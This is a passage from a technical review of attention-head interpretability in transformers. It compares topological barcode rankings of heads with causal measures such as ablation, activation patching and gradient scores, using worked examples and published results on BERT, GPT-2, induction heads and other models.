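The predictive importance of head $h$ is how much its barcode features $b_h(x)$ improve guesses about the label $y$ of a text $x$:

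$$P_h = \max_g \Pr\bigl[g(b_h(x)) = y\bigr] - \max_c \Pr[y = c].$$

Here $g$ ranges over classifiers of a chosen type and $c$ over the labels, and the probabilities refer to new texts. If a head's barcode gives 79% accuracy on sentences of which 69% are acceptable, the head's predictive importance is 10 percentage points. When a classifier also uses features from other heads, the corresponding measure is the accuracy it loses without the features of $h$.

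The causal importance of the head is how much worse the model does when some replacement $a$ takes the place of the head's output:

$$C_h(a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(M_{h\leftarrow a}(x))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(M(x))\bigr].$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_{h\leftarrow a}(x)$ is its output with the replacement, and $L$ is a loss. The loss can measure the distance from the correct answer or from the model's original answer. Li and Janson (2024) prefer the original answer in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Removing a head that causes mistakes lowers a loss based on correct answers but raises one based on the original answers.

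The formula for $P_h$ doesn't involve the layers after head $h$, and the formula for $C_h$ doesn't involve the barcode. Setting the head's output matrix to zero disconnects the head from the rest of the model. The head's attention graph for each text is unchanged, so $P_h$ stays the same, but $C_h$ falls to zero.

Measuring a head's causal importance also requires the model to have a relevant output. Kushnareva and colleagues used a frozen BERT to detect machine-written text, but that model has no output for this label. One could measure how a head affects its predictions of hidden words, but that is a different task. A BERT fine-tuned on acceptability allows a fairer comparison, because predictive and causal importance can both be measured against the same labels.

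*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) orders claims about heads from weak to strong: correlation, decodability, an effect of intervening, a contribution specific to one task, and a mechanistic role. An accurate barcode classifier establishes decodability. Perez and Reinauer's removal experiments establish no more than that, because they retrain the outside classifier and leave BERT unchanged.

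### What attention weights leave out

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write what a head adds to the vector of token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O,$$

where $W^V$ and $W^O$ are the head's value and output matrices and $b^V$ is a constant vector. The attention graph contains the weights $w_{ij}$ but not the vectors $f(x_j)$.

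Two heads in the same layer with the same query and key matrices therefore have identical attention graphs and barcodes, even if their value and output matrices differ. Suppose three such heads each attend from a verb's position to a plural subject with weight 0.8 and to the separator with weight 0.2. $f$ of the subject raises the log-odds of a plural verb by 3 for the first head, lowers them by 3 for the second, and has no effect for the third. If the separator adds nothing, the heads change the log-odds by +2.4, −2.4 and 0, but a classifier that uses only their graphs could not distinguish them.

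In BERT, short vectors partly offset the large attention weights on special tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the attention weight on separators and the length of $f$, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Heads therefore receive little from the separator even when they give it most of their attention, which supports Clark and colleagues' view that this attention is a way of doing nothing. The length of $f$ also grows with a word's rarity (rank correlation 0.75), while the attention weight barely does (0.06). Edges with equal weights can therefore carry different amounts of information. The length of $f$ doesn't fully measure a head's effect either, since the vector that raises the log-odds by 3 could be as long as the one that lowers them by 3.

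### What an ablation replaces

Methods of ablation differ in what they put in place of a head's normal activity, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Method | Replacement | What it leaves intact | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zeros instead of the head's output | The other heads in the layer | Later layers receive unfamiliar input |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over many texts | Whatever the head adds to every text | The average may resemble no real output |
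| Substitute ablation | The head's output on another, randomly chosen text | The normal range of outputs | The output carries information about the wrong text |
| Pattern replacement | Uniform or average attention weights | The value and output matrices | An average pattern hides the importance of a head whose pattern never varies |
| Activation patching | The head's output on a closely matched text | Whatever the two texts share | It detects only what differs between the texts |

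Suppose a head adds 11 to some quantity when the subject is plural and 9 when it is singular, and later layers work properly only when they receive about 10. Zero ablation removes both the constant part and the information about grammatical number, and losing the constant part may do much more damage. Mean ablation inserts 10, which removes only the information about grammatical number. Substitute ablation sometimes inserts 9 for a plural subject, so the later layers receive the value for a singular one.

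Li and Janson distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the text, from spoofing, the damage done by a misleading or unfamiliar replacement. They separate the two by searching for the constant replacement that does the least harm. A constant carries no information about the text, so any further harm from zeros, averages or random substitutes must come from spoofing.

Their test measured the effect of ablating attention heads and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, using sentences that name two people and require the model to choose which one receives an object. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as substitute ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component on this task, nearly nine tenths of the measured effect of zero ablation was spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large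 Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains how this can happen. All components write to a shared vector, so zeroing an irrelevant head can disturb later ones that matter for the task.

Replacing only the attention pattern comes closest to testing a topological signal. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaces the attention matrices of chosen heads with their averages over unlabelled text. In the bracket experiments, Li and colleagues got the same result with average patterns as with uniform ones. Ablating one head at a time had similar but usually weaker effects.

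Even this method can't isolate the barcode, because very different patterns, such as a chain and a star, can have the same bars. So if changing the pattern has an effect, the effect may come from something other than its topology.

Coding errors can also distort measurements of a head's causal importance. GPT-2 joins the outputs of all the heads in a layer and then multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes them. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice *after* this multiplication, and so removed part of every head's contribution. On a word-copying task, the head effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with those measured by zeroing the correct slice before the multiplication, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

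### Activation patching

*PatchLens* (2026) describes activation patching with two prompts: "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". A researcher runs the model on each prompt, then runs it again on the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation was enough to cause the shift in that context.

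The pair of prompts determines what this test detects. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian translation would locate information about language, while pairing it with a prompt about the Louvre would locate information about the landmark. A head that does the same thing for both prompts shows no effect, even if the model relies on it.

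BLiMP's pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences would suit this method when they have matching tokens. One could copy a head's output, or only its attention matrix, from one sentence to the other and measure the change in a fine-tuned model's answer.

The direction of copying also affects what the test shows. Noising copies an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean one and tests whether the original activation was necessary. Denoising copies in the other direction and tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds only when both words are present. Noising the head breaks the completion. Denoising it in a prompt of random words doesn't restore the completion, because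 "Peace" is still missing.

The choice of performance measure can also hide or exaggerate a head's effect. A head that adds 2 to the log-odds of the correct answer raises its probability from 27% to 73% if the log-odds start at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if they start at 4. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda generally favour logit differences over probabilities or accuracy.

In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on copying and 0% on arithmetic. Arithmetic accuracy could not fall any further, and copying accuracy could stay the same even if the model became less confident, so Huang used the log-probability of the correct answer instead. Huang selected five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability by about 0.66.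 The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers.

These heads clearly affect copying, but Huang found no robust evidence that they matter more for copying than for arithmetic. Three of them are in the model's first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which require an earlier layer. High causal importance therefore doesn't identify a head's role any more than high predictive importance does.

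### Two gradient scores

Ablating every head separately takes many runs of the model. To avoid this, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiply each head's output $\text{Att}_h(x)$ by a switch $\xi_h$, which is 1 normally and 0 when the head is off. They then measure how sensitive the model's loss is to the switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\text{Att}_h(x)^{T}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\,\text{Att}_h(x)}\right|.$$

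Perez and Reinauer's topological score $G_h$ also averages absolute gradients, but these are gradients of an outside classifier's logit with respect to the head's persistence images.

Computing $I_h$ involves all the layers between the head and the model's output, while computing $G_h$ involves only the outside classifier. Setting the head's output matrix to zero would disconnect the head and make $I_h$ zero. If the head were in the last layer, this would not change any attention graph, so $G_h$ would stay the same as long as the classifier was unchanged.

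The two scores also treat the size of a head's output differently. The second form of $I_h$ multiplies the gradient by the head's output, while $G_h$ contains only the gradient. A head with a small output therefore gets a low $I_h$ unless the loss is extremely sensitive to that output. Michel and colleagues also rescale their scores within each layer, so a layer with little influence on the model can still contain high-scoring heads.

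Both gradients describe only small changes, so neither necessarily predicts the effect of removing a head. Suppose one head supplies all the evidence for a correct answer, and the answer's log-odds are $6\xi$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-6\xi})$, and its slope at $\xi = 1$ is about −0.015. Switching the head off ($\xi = 0$) raises the loss by 0.69, about 47 times the increase predicted from the slope.

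### Pruning without retraining

Michel and colleagues studied two older models, an English–French translation model and a BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they zeroed one head at a time in the translation model's encoder, the BLEU score changed significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and it rose for four of those. The largest drop was 0.53 points, from a baseline of 36.05.

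They then removed heads in groups, starting with those with the lowest $I_h$. They could remove 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT, about 58 heads in either model, without a noticeable loss in performance. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. So the models needed many of their heads together, even though most could be removed individually. Most layers also worked with a single head if the other layers stayed intact, but keeping only the best head in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source text lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

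Voita and colleagues pruned most of their translation model's encoder heads with little loss in translation quality, but they kept training the model, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the pruned heads had done. The models also differ in other ways, but the contrast between pruning with and without further training resembles the one between training a new barcode classifier without a head's features and removing those features from a fixed classifier.

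Michel and colleagues found that the most important heads were partly stable across test sets. When they removed individual heads, the effects on two test sets for the same task had a correlation above 0.5 in both models.

### Three constructed examples

A head can have predictive importance without causal importance when an earlier layer has already determined the model's answer. Suppose a BERT fine-tuned on acceptability reaches its answer in layer 8 and is right 85% of the time, on a dataset where half the sentences are acceptable. In a layer 10 head, every token gives 0.9 of its attention to the separator if BERT's answer is "acceptable" and 0.6 if it is "unacceptable". The spanning tree is a star in both cases, and the H0 mean is 0.1 for "acceptable" and 0.4 for "unacceptable". A threshold of 0.25 recovers BERT's answer every time and the correct label 85% of the time, so $P_h$ is 35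 points.

Suppose also that the head writes in directions that no later layer uses. Zeroing its output then changes no answers. Patching the vectors in layer 8 would change both the answer and the barcode, because both depend on those vectors. This is plausible, since most rows of a fine-tuned BERT's last-layer attention matrices can't affect its classification either.

Duplicate heads produce a different mismatch. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 when a sentence has a plural subject and 0 when it has a singular one. Each has an H0 mean of 0.2 for plural subjects and 0.3 for singular ones, so either barcode identifies the subject's number perfectly. Later layers use the larger of the two outputs, $a$ and $b$, to set the log-odds of a plural verb:

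$$z = 4\max(a,b) - 2.$$

With a plural subject, $z = 2$ and the plural verb has a probability of 88%. Zeroing only A changes nothing because B still outputs 1, and zeroing only B has no effect either. Zeroing both gives $z = -2$ and a probability of 12%, so accuracy on a balanced set of sentences falls from 100% to 50%. Ablating one head at a time would therefore give each head a causal importance of zero, although the model needs at least one of them.

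Denoising can find either head. Running the model on a sentence with a singular subject and inserting A's output from a sentence with a plural subject raises $z$ from −2 to 2. Gradients can be misleading here. If B's output for plural subjects were 0.99 instead of 1, the gradient of $z$ would be 4 with respect to A's switch and 0 with respect to B's, but removing A would lower $z$ by only 0.04.

In real models, the replacement is often incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when another head fails, and cite work in which these heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to a logit might lower the logit by only 0.6.

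A previous-token head can be causally important without having any predictive importance. Suppose such a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the previous token on every text. All its H0 bars then have length 0.05, so its H0 mean can't predict whether a text repeats itself. But a later induction head uses the previous-token head's output. After "lamp seven green fork lamp", the induction head gives 0.9 of its attention to "seven". If the log-odds that "seven" comes next are −3 plus five times that weight, they equal 1.5, a probability of 82%.

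Zeroing the previous-token head's output removes the information that "seven" followed "lamp". If the induction head then gives "seven" only 0.02 of its attention, the log-odds fall to −2.9 and the probability to 5%. Ranking heads by their barcodes might place the induction head high, because its pattern changes when a text repeats, but would miss the previous-token head, which supplies the information the induction head uses.

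Replacing the previous-token head's attention pattern with its average would also fail to reveal the head's causal importance. The pattern is the same on every text, so the replacement wouldn't change the head's output. Uniform attention would break the mechanism, because each token would receive a mixture of all earlier tokens. Using average patterns therefore tests whether variation in a head's attention matters. This variation is also the only thing barcode features can use to predict a label.

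### Comparing two rankings

To check whether predictive and causal importance agree, one can rank all the heads by each score and compare the rankings. If $r_h$ and $s_h$ are the two ranks of head $h$ among $n$ heads, without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_h (r_h - s_h)^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. With 144 heads, its standard deviation under chance is about 0.08 if the heads are treated as independent. Heads whose removal improves performance rank last by signed effect but may rank near the top by absolute effect, so one has to decide in advance which to use.

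One can also count the heads that appear in both top-$k$ lists. For two unrelated rankings, the expected number is $k^2/n$. For $k = 10$ and 144 heads, that is 100/144, or about 0.7 heads, with these probabilities:

| Heads shared by two top-ten lists | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by chance | 47.5% | 38.0% | 12.2% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap can disagree widely. Suppose two rankings have the same top ten heads but order the other 134 independently. The overlap is perfect, but $\rho$ is only about 0.19, because it depends mostly on the many heads lower down. Now suppose two rankings are identical except that the top ten heads swap places with the next ten. The top-ten lists share no heads, yet $\rho$ is 0.996. Both measures are therefore worth reporting, with overlap given at several values of $k$.

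The number of heads to compare can also depend on the scores. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) takes the highest-ranked heads that together account for half of the total importance, then measures the overlap between two such sets. The paper acknowledges that adding up single-head scores ignores redundancy. Duplicate heads like A and B each score zero and would never enter such a set, so a comparison should include ablations of groups of heads.

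Low agreement between a barcode ranking and a causal method is hard to interpret without knowing how well causal methods agree with each other. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) scored attention heads and feed-forward blocks with two approximate measures of causal importance. On the same examples, the rank correlation between the two averaged only 0.36. The sets of components they selected for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, which means that two sets of equal size would share about 37% of their members. A correlation of 0.3 between a barcode ranking and one of these measures would therefore be almost as high as the correlation between the measures themselves. By contrast, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of only 0.017 between heads' similarity to brain recordings and their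 patching effects.

Noise also limits how closely two rankings can agree. Computing a ranking separately on each half of the data shows how stable it is. Huang's ablation ranking had a correlation of 0.974 between halves. If these correlations were 0.8 for a causal ranking and 0.5 for a barcode ranking, the correlation between the two rankings would be unlikely to exceed about $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.63$, even if the underlying importances agreed perfectly.

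The two rankings can also agree because both favour the same layers. If both top-ten lists come from the last three layers of BERT, they draw on only 36 heads, and the expected overlap by chance is 100/36, or about 2.8 heads. Three shared heads would then be unremarkable, although they would be strong evidence if each list could come from anywhere in the model. For ablations, Huang's layer-matched control compares the selected heads with random heads from the same layers. For two lists of heads, the equivalent control is to shuffle the scores within each layer and recompute the overlap.

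## Where head rankings and ablation disagree

Comparing a barcode ranking with a causal one requires removing the top-ranked heads from the model itself, which no study from 2022 to 2026 appears to have done. In the main BERT studies, Kushnareva, Cherniavskii, Proskurina and their colleagues kept all of BERT's heads active. Perez and Reinauer cite head pruning as related work, but they removed heads only from the input to their separate classifier. Bazarova and colleagues rank heads in much larger models by a topological score, but they use the ranking to choose which heads supply their detector's input.

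The missing test, head ablation, is standard. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention patterns as a source of hypotheses and ablation as a way to check them.

Some topological work does intervene on models, but in other ways. *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) prunes whole layers, so its results can't be assigned to single heads. Noël (2025), in *Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers*, works in the opposite direction, removing heads and then measuring the attention graph. The measure is algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_2$ of

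$$L = D - \bar W, \qquad \bar W = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{A_h + A_h^{T}}{2},$$

where $A_h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$, $H$ is the number of heads in the layer, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of $\bar W$. The eigenvalue is zero exactly when the graph falls into separate pieces, so it is related to the component count $\beta_0$.

Noël compared active sentences with their passive versions in 20 languages. In Phi-3-Mini, English passives lowered connectivity in layers 2 to 5 by 0.446, French passives lowered it by 0.134, and the other languages showed almost no change. Noël then removed 4 to 16 early heads, chosen by their position in the model. Removing 16 heads from LLaMA-3.2-1B caused a lasting shift in connectivity. The ablations had only small effects in Phi-3-Mini, although it had by far the largest shift between active and passive sentences.

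These ablations show how heads affect the graph, but not whether heads with a distinctive graph affect the model's answers. Connectivity is also computed from an average over all the heads in a layer, so no head has its own score. Noël links connectivity to behaviour with a correlation of −0.976, over 20 data points, between the change in connectivity and the change in Phi-3-Mini's loss. If the points are languages, English and French largely determine this figure. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) gives the same coefficient for ten points, so it is unclear what the points are.

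The best available evidence therefore comes from heads ranked by other properties of attention. When removing a top-ranked head has little effect, other heads may perform the same function (redundancy), or later layers may not use its output (unused information). The experiment may also measure something the head doesn't contribute to (task mismatch), or the ablation method may distort the result.

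### Concentrated attention without an effect

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that reads table rows with known labels and predicts the label of a new row. Each of its 18 layers has three heads that relate the table's columns to one another. In one task, each row contains three random numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and its label is $ab + c$.

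In layer 0, heads 0 and 2 both have an attention entropy of 0.22, on a scale where 1 means uniform attention. Removing head 0 has almost no effect, but removing head 2 has an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of head 0 or head 1 in any layer. In a second task, where the label is the square of the sum of 50 numbers, the two heads have entropies of 0.22 and 0.24. Removing head 2 has an effect of 0.066, while removing head 0 again has almost none.

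A ranking by H0 mean could easily be wrong in the same way, since it also gives high scores to concentrated attention regardless of its target. The simplest explanation is that the model's output doesn't depend on what head 0 writes in layer 0. Redundancy is also possible, because Gupta and colleagues report removing only one head at a time. The model has 54 of these heads, so removing head 0 in a pair with each of the others would take only 53 more ablations.

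Even the two causal methods disagree in this model. Activation patching on the first task gives similar peak scores for all three heads (0.228, 0.196 and 0.228), and head 2 peaks in layer 6 instead of layer 0. Gupta and colleagues note that head 2 also has its lowest entropy in layer 6, but the difference from layer 0 is tiny (0.21 versus 0.22), so entropy would be a poor guide to which layer matters.

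What a head attends to can matter more than how strongly it attends. *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (2025) sorts the heads of a vision-language model by whether they favour the image, the system prompt or the rest of the text, and masks the top four of each type. It reports the effect on CHAIR, a measure of how often image captions mention objects that are not there. Masking the image heads gives a score of 46.0, while masking the system-prompt heads gives 20.0, the same as masking random heads.

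The system prompt comes at the start of the input, so these heads may include attention sinks. The paper suggests that they are redundant, but the result would look the same if heads were inactive when they attended to the system prompt. An image head and a system-prompt head could also have equally short H0 bars, so a barcode ranking might not separate them.

### Heads that affect one output but not another

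Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, with genes as its tokens. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ranks Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention weights recover known regulatory links, in which one gene controls another. The top five heads have AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.75, and the average across all heads is 0.58.

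Kendiukhov then set the outputs of selected heads to zero and measured how well the model's gene-to-gene scores predicted which genes change when an experiment suppresses one gene.

| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

The drop for random heads is statistically significant but small, at 0.007, or about 3% of the model's advantage over guessing. None of the drops for top-ranked heads is significant. Replacing the attention of the top five or ten heads with uniform weights changed the score by no more than 0.001.

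Kendiukhov concludes that the information is distributed redundantly across the network. Some of the results fit better with a mismatch between what the heads do and what the gene-suppression task tests. Removing the regulatory heads changed Geneformer's output logits 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. These heads therefore considerably affect the model's output, even though removing them hardly changes the gene-suppression score.

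The way the score is computed may explain more of the result. Its baseline of 0.704 equals the AUROC of the attention weights in layer 13, which suggests the score comes from those weights. If so, nothing after layer 13's attention step can affect it. This would explain why removing all 18 heads of layer 14, or the feed-forward blocks of layers 13 to 15, left the score exactly at baseline. It could also explain why random heads matter more than the top heads. The regulatory signal is concentrated in late layers, while a random set would include more of the early heads that feed into layer 13. Comparing the top heads with random heads from the same layers would test this.

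The task may not need attention. The variance of each gene's activity, which requires no model, predicts the affected genes with an AUROC of 0.881. Adding attention weights to such simple statistics changed the AUROC by −0.0004. A barcode ranking could have the same problem if length or word frequency predicted its label.

Ablation also can't reveal a head's importance if the model doesn't show the behaviour being tested. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 random words followed by a repeat of one from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had come after it the first time. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, this probability was 0.00065 with the top induction head removed and 0.00059 with the top 300 removed. Both are below the 0.002 that an even spread over the 500 words would give. The model therefore showed hardly any induction to lose, and the result gives little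 information about the ranking of its heads. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B did show induction, and the probability fell from 0.00417 with one induction head removed to 0.00018 with 100 removed.

### Heads that cover for one another

Redundancy is easiest to see in the work on induction heads by Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. The models read a block of 128 random tokens and then an exact copy of it. Copying makes the second block much easier to predict, and the induction gain measures by how much:

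$$G = \text{average loss on the first block} - \text{average loss on the second block}.$$

In GPT-2 small, the loss is 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40. Wang ranked the heads by induction score and replaced the outputs of the top five with their averages. The losses became 12.51 and 7.65, which reduced the gain by 60.8% to 4.86. In GPT-2-medium, the same procedure raised the loss on the second block only from 0.20 to 0.62 and reduced the gain by 4.7%.

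Wang also grouped heads using only the model's weights. Two heads are strongly coupled if one writes in directions that the other reads, and a clustering algorithm divides the network of strong couplings into groups. The table shows the effect of removing the top five induction heads, the group that contains most of them, or both.

| Model | Heads in model | Heads in group | Top five removed | Group removed, except the top five | Whole group removed | As many random heads from outside the group |
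|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 384 | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 720 | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

(Above 100%, the model predicts the copy worse than the original block.)

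Removing the top five heads destroys the largest share of the gain in GPT-Neo, 63.7%, but this figure is hard to interpret because removing 32 random heads does nearly the same damage in that model. Wang also treats GPT-Neo as a caveat rather than as evidence. In the other five models, removing the top five destroys between 3.6% and 60.8% of the gain.

Part of the variation comes from always removing five heads, which is 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2-large. The fraction removed can't be the whole explanation, because removing five heads from Pythia-2.8B, only 0.5% of its total, still destroys 41.3% of the gain. The case for redundancy is strongest in GPT-2 small and GPT-2-medium, where the groups are fairly small and removing random heads does little damage. The group in GPT-2-large contains a quarter of the model's heads, and removing it also raises the loss on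 ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the damage goes well beyond copying.

The group's makeup in GPT-2 small shows how much single ablations can miss. The group contains the five induction heads, a previous-token head in layer 4, and 24 other heads.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Gain destroyed | Median for matched random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The 24 other heads | 13.5% | 5.6% |
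| Both of these together | 72.9% | 2.8% |

Removing one random set of heads matched to the 24 eliminated 36.1% of the gain, so the 13.5% lost by removing the 24 themselves is not unusual. But removing the previous-token head as well raises the loss to 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of the separate effects. Some of the 24 heads apparently compensate when the previous-token head is removed, and vice versa.

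A barcode ranking could place the previous-token head near the bottom if its bars hardly vary between texts. Ranking heads by single ablations would also make it look minor, at 1.9%. The two rankings would then agree, but both would understate the head's importance.

Redundancy is a less secure explanation for the small effects that Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) found in a DeBERTa classifier. The classifier detects prompt injection, text that tries to override a language model's instructions. Their influence score for head $h$ in layer $k$ is

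$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\,C_{k,h}\,\alpha_k.$$

Here $\Delta_{k,h}$ measures how far the head's output points towards "injection" rather than "benign", $C_{k,h}$ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and $\alpha_k$ is the layer's share of the total. Unlike a barcode, the score accounts for what a head writes, but it leaves out effects that reach the answer through later layers.

The test set had 30,000 texts, a third of them attacks. Removing the six heads with the most influence on correctly detected attacks lowered the classifier's F1 score from 0.912 to 0.898. It missed 257 more attacks and correctly classified 50 more benign texts. Removing the six heads with the most influence on correct "benign" answers lowered F1 by 0.009, but this mainly affected the detection of attacks. The classifier missed 138 more attacks and misclassified only nine more benign texts.

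Bouger and colleagues suggest that other heads compensate for the missing ones, and leave this for future work. Their ablation results include no random heads, so we can't tell whether removing any six heads would lower F1 by about 0.01. The full score also doesn't consistently beat its parts. For the "benign" heads, ranking by $\Delta_{k,h}$ alone finds six heads whose removal lowers F1 by 0.015. The results support a causal role for the selected heads, but only weakly support the ranking. Removing larger groups, with random groups for comparison, would show whether the heads compensate for one another.

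### Rankings that ablation confirms

Ablation has also clearly confirmed some rankings. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching on repeated random tokens. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% and 3% of heads with averages (about 10 and 31 heads in Llama, and 23 and 69 in InternLM2). For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

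In one task, the prompt contains ten letter sequences, each labelled "Foo" if it alternates between two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if it is random. The model must then label a new sequence. In another task, "Foo" means a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" means a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tasks.

| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Induction pattern blocked in top 3% | Random 3% removed |
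|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

Removing the top heads does much more damage than removing random ones, and in Llama it reduces performance on the letter task to near chance. The effect is smaller on ordinary language tasks, but the ranking still matters. For example, when Llama classifies sentences as subjective or objective, removing the top 1% of heads eliminates 63.8% of the improvement from having ten examples instead of none, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On hate-speech detection, however, removing Llama's induction heads does no more damage than removing random heads.

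The blocked-pattern column comes from an experiment closer to what a barcode measures. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy fell in both models, so the attention pattern itself matters, not only the heads' average output.

Blocking also distorts the attention that remains. Suppose an induction head gives 0.9 of its attention to the token it should copy, 0.06 to the first token and 0.04 to an unrelated word. Blocking the link to the token it should copy makes the softmax rescale the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, so the unrelated word contributes ten times as much as before. This may be why blocking the pattern hurts InternLM2 more than replacing the heads' outputs with averages does. In Llama, blocking does less damage than removal, so the distortion can't be the main effect everywhere.

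Bajaj and colleagues found similar agreement in 2026, in models from four families. Removing 100 induction heads generally reduced the preference for the word that had followed the earlier occurrence, most clearly in models that started with a strong preference. But removing 100 random heads increased the probability of that word in seven of the eight models. When random removal has this effect, comparing only with the intact model would understate the effect of the top heads.

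These rankings agree with ablation because the score tests whether a head attends to a particular target, and attending to that target can solve the tasks. Removing ten or more heads at once also overcomes some of the redundancy that Wang found with five. A barcode ranking could be tested on equally large groups, but its score would not specify a target, so there would be less reason to expect agreement.

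### What ablation would show about a barcode ranking

The obvious place to start is the BERT model that Perez and Reinauer fine-tuned on CoLA, with their ten top-ranked heads. One would remove these heads from BERT, and for comparison remove random sets of ten from the same layers. The main outcome would be BERT's own acceptability judgements, without retraining. The results could fall into several patterns:

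| Result | Most likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The top ten do much more damage than random heads from the same layers | BERT uses these heads to judge acceptability | Change only their attention patterns |
| The top ten do little damage alone, but much more once similar heads are gone too | Redundancy | Find which heads can replace which |
| Even large groups of top-ranked heads can go without loss | Unused information | Patch the heads' outputs between paired sentences |
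| The judgements stay the same, but another task suffers | Task mismatch | Rank the heads again for the other task |
| Zeroing does much more damage than using average outputs | Choice of ablation | Find the replacement that does the least damage |

The third pattern is a real possibility for this model, because most of the last-layer attention that shapes the barcodes can't affect BERT's answer.

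The first pattern would be the best result for the ranking, but it would still not show that BERT uses the *topology* of these heads. A test of that can use the fact that renumbering the tokens leaves a barcode unchanged. One would replace a head's attention matrix $A$ with

$$A' = PAP^{T},$$

where $P$ is a matrix that permutes the tokens. The rows of the new matrix still sum to one, but the links join different tokens. If BERT's accuracy falls as much as when the head is absent, the head's importance lies in which tokens it links, and the barcode doesn't record this. If accuracy survives, the model may depend only on properties that renumbering preserves, such as how concentrated the attention is. In a decoder, most permutations would make tokens attend to later ones, so this version of the test suits encoders.

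Low-ranked heads need ablating too. If one of them proves essential, the ranking may still be useful for prediction, but one can't use it to decide which heads are safe to prune.

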